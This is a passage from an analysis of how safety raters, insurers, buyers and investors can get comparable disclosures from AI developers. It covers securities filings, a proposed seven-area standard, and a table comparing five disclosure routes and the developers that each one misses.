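In its amended S-1 of 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than to what it had observed in current ones. A safety rater would want this information. METR had published its assessment five days earlier. The filing put the company's position in a document with legal consequences, although the timing doesn't show that investors forced the disclosure.

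Under securities law, disclosure depends on what would matter to an investor, which can differ from what would matter to someone harmed by a model. The theft of a copy of A-1 might be material because it destroys A's competitive advantage, while a modest increase in the risk to people outside the company might not be. Each company also writes its own risk factors, so "our models could cause serious harm" may appear in both A's and B's filings even if their safeguards differ greatly.

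### A standard list for markets

Insurers, buyers and investors could compare developers more easily if they all used the same information. Tomei and colleagues therefore argue for standardised disclosures alongside regulation, and don't claim that markets alone can protect the public. They want to standardise disclosures in seven areas: data acquisition and privacy, energy, compute allocation, intended model behaviour, interpretability, open-source practices and adversarial testing.

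Compute allocation looks like a better choice after METR's experience, since it was the subject of the check that Anthropic dropped. A developer could report the share of its research computing that it uses for safety, and an auditor could compare the figure with computing records. "Safety" would need a careful definition. If developer A counts reinforcement learning that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests as safety work and developer B counts it as ordinary training, A will appear to use more computing for safety than B even if they allocate their computing identically.

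Intended behaviour is also a useful addition, because testers need to know what the developer meant the model to do before they can call something a failure. Energy use matters to investors and for the environment but is little help in judging safety. Interpretability is important but has no accepted measure for comparing developers on one scale.

None of the seven headings covers incidents during use or the security of model weights, which an insurer would want to know about before almost anything on the list. The list is a sensible agenda for standard-setters, but a rater would still have to add these two topics, define each item, and specify its format, who receives it and how it is checked.

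### Which developers these routes miss

Each route can obtain something that current laws don't give a rater, though usually for someone else's eyes.

| Route | What it can add to the law | Obstacle to comparison | Developers it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Staff interviews, internal benchmark trends and the effect of AI on research speed | Different scopes, redactions and delays | Those that invite nobody |
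| Hiroshima reports | Answers to the same questions from companies in several countries | Free-text answers | Those that decline to report |
| Insurance | Security practices and past losses | Separate forms and confidential answers | Those that bear their own losses |
| Procurement | Notice of changes, tests on the buyer's own tasks and a right to audit | Different contract terms | Those with few large customers, or whose models anyone can download |
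| Securities filings | Risks and policy decisions that matter to investors | Each company judges what is material | Those that don't sell securities to the public |

A developer with a lot to hide can avoid all five. It could raise money privately, cover its own losses, ignore every questionnaire, and release its weights for anyone to download. A bank that downloaded the model would have no contract that let it ask the developer about training data, and the bank's insurer could question only the bank.

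A rater can still put some pressure on such a developer by listing it beside the others and marking each item it refused to supply as "withheld". Buyers who see one company's withheld items next to eight completed columns are more likely to infer that the missing information is unfavourable, as unravelling requires. But they will ignore the gaps if the model is cheap enough and the harm would fall on someone else. Only a legal duty will then make the developer disclose.
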